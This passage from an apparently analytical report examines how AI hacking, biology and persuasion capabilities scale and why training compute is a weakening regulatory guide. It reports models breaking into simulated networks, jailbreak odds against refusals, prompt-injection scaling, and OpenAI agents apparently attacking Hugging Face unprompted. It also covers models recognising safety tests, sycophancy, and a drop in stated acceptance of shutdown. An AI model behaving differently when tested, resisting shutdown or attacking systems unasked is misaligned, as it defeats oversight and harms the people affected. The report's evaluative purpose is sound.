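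Isolated tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. An intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next, and recover when something fails. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has planted weaknesses and no active defenders. It requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route to the target.

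| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first reported result | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later reported result | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
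| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. Each version had only ten runs, so luck could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do. A regulator that assessed a model only once, when it crossed a compute threshold, could miss such a change.

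### The hardest test so far

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The models started without a password and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that can give an intruder control of the research systems. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

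Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services directly from their starting point. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore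 weak evidence that the models could have broken in from outside, but much stronger evidence of what they can do once they are inside the network.

The cause of the jump from no successes to success in every completed run is unclear, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares finished commercial models, not models that differ only in training compute. OpenAI may have used more compute to train GPT-6 Astra than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could also have improved the training in other ways. Nobody has published an experiment on hacking like the one on persuasion, in which researchers gave models of many sizes the same post-training.

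### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines dangerous hacking ability by what a model can do, not by compute. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

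OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. In August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. When it launched Astra in September, it confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one of its tests, compared with 34 for Sol.

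The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the company has conflicting incentives. A high rating can delay a release and require expensive precautions, but it also advertises the model's power. AISI's later results make the rating plausible but don't fully confirm it, because Zero Energy is a simulation and the definition partly concerns real systems.

The rating also describes the hazard rather than the risk, which depends on the safeguards. OpenAI reports that, on a set of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI places tighter limits on accounts it considers risky, but refusals alone are still unlikely to stop a patient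 attacker.

### How coding skill becomes hacking skill

Claude Mythos Preview shows why developers can't easily leave hacking ability out of a useful model. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program that crashes. The model reads the code, works out which input causes the crash, writes a test that reproduces it, runs the test and reads the error. An attacker needs all of these steps too, but then wants the model to turn the crash into a way to run commands on someone else's computer instead of removing the flaw.

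If hacking is largely a use of general coding skill, the two should improve at about the same pace. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software tasks. Similar rates don't prove a common cause, since developers may also train their models specifically on security problems. But models from different companies have also reached similar levels within a short time, which would be less surprising if the companies were mainly improving a general skill that every customer wants. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored around 50% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

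The same skill is useful to defenders. XBOW, a company that tests customers' security by attacking their systems, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code. But they have to fix each flaw and get everyone to install the update, while an attacker may need only one machine without the update.

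Strict refusals can therefore also do harm, because a model that won't discuss how an attack works is of little use to someone trying to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders complained of frequent refusals, and in August OpenAI introduced a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for those it had vetted. That approach seems sensible as long as the company can tell defenders from attackers and keep the model from being stolen.

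### Biology

The best-known biology tests measure what a model knows about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems, such as why an experiment with a virus has failed, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In results published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. A model that outperforms specialists at troubleshooting could plausibly help a novice, but the test doesn't involve novices or laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

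Scores also depend on how developers run the test. In the version used for Beam, 172 of the 279 questions require images, and the report covers only the other 107. Beam's score is therefore not directly comparable with that of a model tested on all 279.

AI companies have used such tests, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions show that the companies could no longer demonstrate safety with their tests, but not that anyone could have made a weapon with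 the models.

The evidence on compute is limited here too. The clearest comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who trained protein models of different sizes with the same design and data. The larger models made better predictions about viral proteins, but these models don't answer questions or guide a novice through an experiment. Chatbot comparisons are usually between one generation and the next, so, as with hacking, they can't isolate the effect of compute.

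### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with actual laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

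The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a glowing protein. The team gave participants goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions. Participants also had to pick the right chemicals from a list that included irrelevant ones.

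The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people complete the tasks.

The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference either. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small disadvantage and a substantial benefit, but it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these models and users.

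There were some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might be able to finish in a year.

### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

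A test question usually comes from an expert, who has already identified the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice has to do all of that alone. If her cells are dying, she may not notice, or may not know that the colour of the liquid is worth mentioning. Even if the model gives a good answer, she has to follow it without contaminating the sample.

She also has to recognise bad answers. In the DNA task, models often suggested wrong sequences and chemicals, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. A specialist might have spotted the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

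Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Participants had just four hours of general training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Today's models are better at long tasks and might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI in late 2026. It is still good evidence that a developer can't work out from a model's exam score alone how much it helps people in a laboratory.

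### Marginal risk

Even if a model can help with something dangerous, it adds little danger if people could do the same thing just as easily without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called the added danger marginal risk, meaning the extent to which a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond existing technology such as web search. They wrote about models with downloadable parameters, so they also compared them with closed models. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

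- Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
- Assess the risk that exists without the model.
- Assess the defences that already exist.
- Present evidence of how much the model adds to the risk.
- Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
- State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, based on experience with earlier digital technology. They expected this assessment to change as models and defences developed.

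For biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, because the comparison group could use the internet. For novices using mid-2025 models, its results fit a small increase in risk better than a large one. But the team provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps someone obtain them or get past a supplier's checks. It also did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can tell good advice from bad.

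In the 2026 study, AI was more persuasive than skilled people. Its low cost may be the greater danger. The team paid the professional fundraisers £140 an hour, while an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money. A propagandist who could never have hired a thousand debaters can now use a more persuasive AI system instead. Still, the study measured opinions and small donations, not election results, and the long-term effect on opinions was small.

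The 2024 judgement on hacking is out of date. AISI noted in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. No earlier scanning tool could work through a hardened network by itself for $168. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. They may mainly speed up criminal groups that already have good hackers, but they may also let amateurs carry out attacks that were previously beyond them.

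The risk from hacking also depends on existing defences. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models can possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British organisations by themselves, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. He adds that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time. He expects models with downloadable parameters to reach this level during 2027. AISI's tests with the safeguards switched off would then show fairly well what anyone could use.

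Attackers have now used AI in real attacks, but it is unclear how much AI adds to the risk. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Criminals were breaking into government networks long before they had language models, so to estimate how much AI added, investigators would have to establish what it did and whether the attackers could have succeeded without it.

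The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is different because no person is known to have ordered it, so it probably would not have happened without the models. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for deliberate misuse, and it does not obviously cover a model that causes harm without being told to.

Developers can also hide a growing risk if they compare each new model only with the best one already available, because each release may seem to add little even if the total increase over three years is large. Regulators should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2022.

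| Hazard | Type of evidence | Link to training compute | Link to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Randomised experiments with thousands of people | About 1.6 to 1.8 points per tenfold increase, but post-training can add more | Changes opinions and small donations, with most of the effect gone within months; effect on elections unknown |
| Hacking | Timed tasks, simulated networks and reports of real attacks | Rapid growth across model generations, with the effect of compute not isolated | AI-assisted attacks have disrupted services, but how much AI added is mostly unknown |
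| Biology | Knowledge tests, companies' precautionary ratings and one large laboratory trial | Controlled evidence from protein models; for chatbots, mainly comparisons between generations | No clear benefit to novices with mid-2025 models; effect of late-2026 models unknown |

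## Which faults get worse with scale and which get better

The harm a model can cause depends both on its abilities, such as hacking or troubleshooting experiments with viruses, and on its tendencies, such as flattering users, inventing references or breaking rules to finish a task. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. This is broadly true of abilities, but tendencies can improve or worsen with scale. For example, a larger model might lie more skilfully but less often.

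Tendencies are also easier to change than abilities. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for instance, undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A trend across model sizes can therefore disappear when developers change their post-training.

### A contest to find tasks that larger models do worse

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find examples, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 entries and tested them on models trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

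McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models did worse:

- Memorised text overrides the instruction. When a prompt asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and began "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models more often preferred "fonder".
- The model imitates a common human mistake. If John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet. Larger models rejected this valid argument.
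- An easier task distracts from the real one. Given "A beagle is not a type of" and a choice between "dog" and "pigeon", larger models leaned towards "dog".
- The examples in the prompt mislead. One prompt showed bets in which the wise choice had also paid off, then asked about a bet in which it hadn't. Larger models tended to judge the bet by its result.

The beagle question suggests that such a trend could reverse. The smallest models can't handle the format, so their answers are effectively random. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs but don't process the "not", so they are consistently wrong. A still larger model might process it and answer correctly.

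*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Extending the contest's trends to PaLM would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for seven tasks. The recovery was often partial, though, and on some tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

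In the prompt injection task, models had to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved with scale until about 10^21 FLOP, then declined as models became able to understand and follow the planted instructions. This fault matters more now that agents read web pages and emails written by strangers.

Most of the contest's other tasks are now mainly of historical interest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three models scored above 98% on arguments like the one about John's pet, and most were nearly perfect on the tasks with misleading examples. The nine tasks did not include prompt injection. The paper also didn't compare smaller and larger versions of the same model, so its results don't show how size affects performance.

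### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested for it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave Anthropic's models a short biography of an imaginary user, then asked a question on which such a person would probably hold a particular view. Larger models gave the answer matching that view more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language-processing research.

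The models tended to agree with the views of the person described in a biography even before reinforcement learning from human ratings, and that training did not stop this. Part of the trend may come from skill, because a model has to infer those views from the biography before it can agree with them.

More recent evidence suggests that post-training can make a model more sycophantic without any increase in scale. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

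*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, so developers who train on such ratings have a commercial reason to keep some of the sycophancy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, and the older trend is weak evidence about today's models.

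### Invented answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and early tests suggested that larger models did so more often. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest models of 2021 were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions better. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tests on which performance later recovered as models grew.

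For questions with a definite answer, a model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer, so

share wrong = 1 − share right − share declined

Scale mostly helps with the share right, since larger models know more facts. The share declined depends heavily on post-training. OpenAI published these results in 2025 for two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
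|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answers slightly fewer questions correctly, but it gives about a third as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank it below the older model, even though it would be the better choice for a lawyer who needs real citations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to guess when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a right answer earns one point, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With a three-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Regulators could require developers to report the shares of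 right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses without choosing a penalty.

### Recognising a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signs of this recognition in models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use. They used the average difference to build a probe, a simple detector, and applied it to 400 other prompts.

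Chaudhary and colleagues measured the probe's success by the chance that it would rank a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The probes did better on larger models, and they report that the score's distance from 0.5 follows a power law.

The evidence for that law is thin. The paper gives neither an exponent nor a measure of fit. It mentions 15 models, but the four families in its main analysis contain only ten. It leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have seen the test material in training. The distance from 0.5 also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually break down.

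*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no general law. Across six Qwen 2.5 models of increasing size, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test. This workshop paper covers only 11 models, but its results are enough to make forecasts from the supposed law unreliable.

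There is stronger evidence that models carry this information at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe scores above 0.7 for all six open models it examined. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and asking the model isn't a reliable check either. In Manek's experiment, the probe scored 0.87 on the smallest Llama model, but the model did little better than chance when he asked it to tell tests from ordinary use.

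Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. A regulator would measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the model's rate in ordinary use. The model would have an 82% chance of passing 100 independent tests without a failure, compared with 13% if it recognised none of them.

The problem affects some tests more than others. A model can't fake a successful break-in to a simulated network, so a success still proves it has the ability. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back. Good behaviour is the least informative result, and regulators rely on it when a developer claims a model refuses harmful requests. Developers can make tests more realistic and check samples of real use after release. Auditors may also need access to a model's internal activity, because they can't run a probe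 through an ordinary chat window.

### Whether errors are systematic or random

Two models can fail equally often in very different ways. One might recommend the same wrong drug every time, while the other recommends a different one at each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

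error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 0, a model that always outputs 2 has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 0. A model that outputs 2 half the time and −2 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 4. The team calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

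In tests of science questions, programming and safety, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take more reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same task. Even then, the longer attempts were more random, though about equally accurate, possibly because a long chain of argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became more systematic as model size increased, while errors on the hardest questions stayed equally random or became more random. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

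The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure is only a ratio, so a model with almost no errors counts as highly incoherent if the few that remain are random. A high score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can pursue a harmful plan. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In a reply, the paper's team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications.

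The experiments also leave out a major source of systematic error, which is a mismatch between what developers train for and what they want. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind, but they warn that where one exists, it could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. Sycophancy is an example, because a model that learns perfectly from raters who reward flattery will still flatter users.

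Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Repeated tests reveal them, and averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging doesn't correct systematic errors, and it can't help once an agent has deleted a file.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Developers can also scale up the reasoning a model does before it answers. This usually helps, but Gema and colleagues built tasks where it lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, while o3's was more stable.

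The team designed these tasks to find failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. On standard school arithmetic, longer reasoning did little harm.

More reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and R1's hardly changed. These results come from a questionnaire and don't show whether the models would try to avoid shutdown, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Still, a developer that tests a model only with short reasoning could miss behaviour that appears when a customer selects longer reasoning, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

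### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Some tests that developers present as measures of safety mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, checked for this across dozens of models. It combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the kind of common factor that explains why models improve at many tasks together, and then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it.

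Scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of whether a model knows what people consider ethical, rose strongly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and still report progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Other measures, such as social bias and resistance to attempts to get around a model's refusals, did not reliably improve with capability. On WMDP, the test of knowledge related to weapons, more capable models were more hazardous.

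An improvement that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, patients benefit even if the improvement isn't classed as safety research. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability. The correlations may also reflect post-training, because the companies with the largest models can usually spend the most on it. The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so a benchmark that was independent of capability then may not be now.

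Even so, the method is useful for checking companies' claims. If a developer reports that its new model is safer, a regulator can ask whether its safety score rose more than the model's general ability would predict.

### Which risks grow with scale

The trends are easier to understand if we group faults by cause. Some faults require skill, some come from a lack of it, and others come from what developers reward in training.

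| Fault | Main cause | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for weapons | Skill | Worse |
| Reciting memorised text | Skill | Usually worse |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a text | Skill | Worse above about 10^21 FLOP in models up to 2023; current trend unclear |
| Recognising tests | Probably skill | Disputed |
| Overlooking a "not" or rejecting a valid argument | Lack of skill | Often worse at first, then better |
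| Repeating popular misconceptions | Lack of skill | Worse in early models, then better |
| Guessing instead of declining to answer | Training rewards | Depends mostly on post-training |
| Sycophancy | Training rewards, partly skill | Worse in 2022 models; now depends heavily on post-training |

"Risk grows with scale" is therefore a reasonable rule for weapons knowledge and memorisation, but probably a poor one for misconceptions and simple logical mistakes. The rule isn't much use for sycophancy or guessing, because a developer can greatly reduce or increase either without changing the amount of pretraining. A small model with millions of users may need the same tests for those two faults as the largest model on the market.

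## Why training compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability

A compute threshold is a fixed number, but the capability developers can get from that many FLOP keeps rising. They find better training methods, put more work into post-training, let finished models reason for longer, and train small models on the answers of large ones. All of these can raise capability without a matching rise in pretraining compute.

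### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. Chinchilla improved it by balancing parameters and training tokens better. Other improvements come from better data and from designs that use only part of the network for each token.

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it in later years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites two such measurements for image classifiers. In one, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. In the other, which ran to 2022, the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

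*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models: the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. This means it halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The estimate comes from more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023, all measured by how well they predicted standard texts. The paper fitted these results to a scaling law in which each parameter and each token contributes more every year.

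*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given point on it falls about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. It is not surprising that this figure is higher than the earlier method's, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which that method mostly missed.

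Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still. They compare the training compute used by the first model to reach a certain score with the smallest amounts used by later models that match it. One such estimate is in the title of Aaron Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), which he describes as a quick analysis. A developer catching up knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs, so this figure partly measures imitation.

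The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

The bottom-right figure is less than 1/600 of the compute used to train GPT-3, which isn't credible for a model with today's frontier abilities. A 60-fold rate might hold for some months after a new capability appears, but surely not for years. Even at threefold a year, a compute threshold written into law today would apply to noticeably more capable models by the time a typical legislature revised it.

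All of these figures also assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much worse they performed. The 2024 estimate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100-fold of this at small scale. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. So a university lab with a few chips has gained far less from better algorithms than the largest companies have.

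The pace may also have changed since these studies. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, as saying that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

### Gains after pretraining

The clearest evidence on post-training comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most also appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

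| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a rule based on pretraining. It probably took over five times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, and it predicts text better than any other OpenAI model in the table, but o1 and o3 both score higher. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

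Reinforcement learning also takes compute, of course, and its returns have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study them. Pretraining loss falls along a power law, but the success rate under reinforcement learning followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

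R₀ is the model's success rate before this training, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid. Ten times that compute adds 16 points, raising it to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only 3 points, leaving it just under 60%.

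The team tested the formula by predicting the later part of a single run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the prediction matched the results well. They also found that some training methods raise the highest performance a model can reach, while others mostly change how quickly it approaches that limit. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute on reinforcement learning and end up with models of different ability, however long both continued training.

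GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI explains partly by how little compute early reinforcement learning used (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, 2025). Until the first reasoning models, companies used very little compute on post-training compared with pretraining, so they could multiply that amount many times over without adding much to the total. In 2025, extra post-training on a smaller model improved results more than extra pretraining did. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so the comparison is an outside estimate.

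Developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute only while it used far less compute than pretraining. Once it uses about as much, each further tenfold increase adds heavily to the total. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. From charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models, he estimates that a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. If he is right, some of the recent weakening of the link between compute and capability was a one-off, and total training compute could become a better guide to capability again, provided that it includes reinforcement learning.

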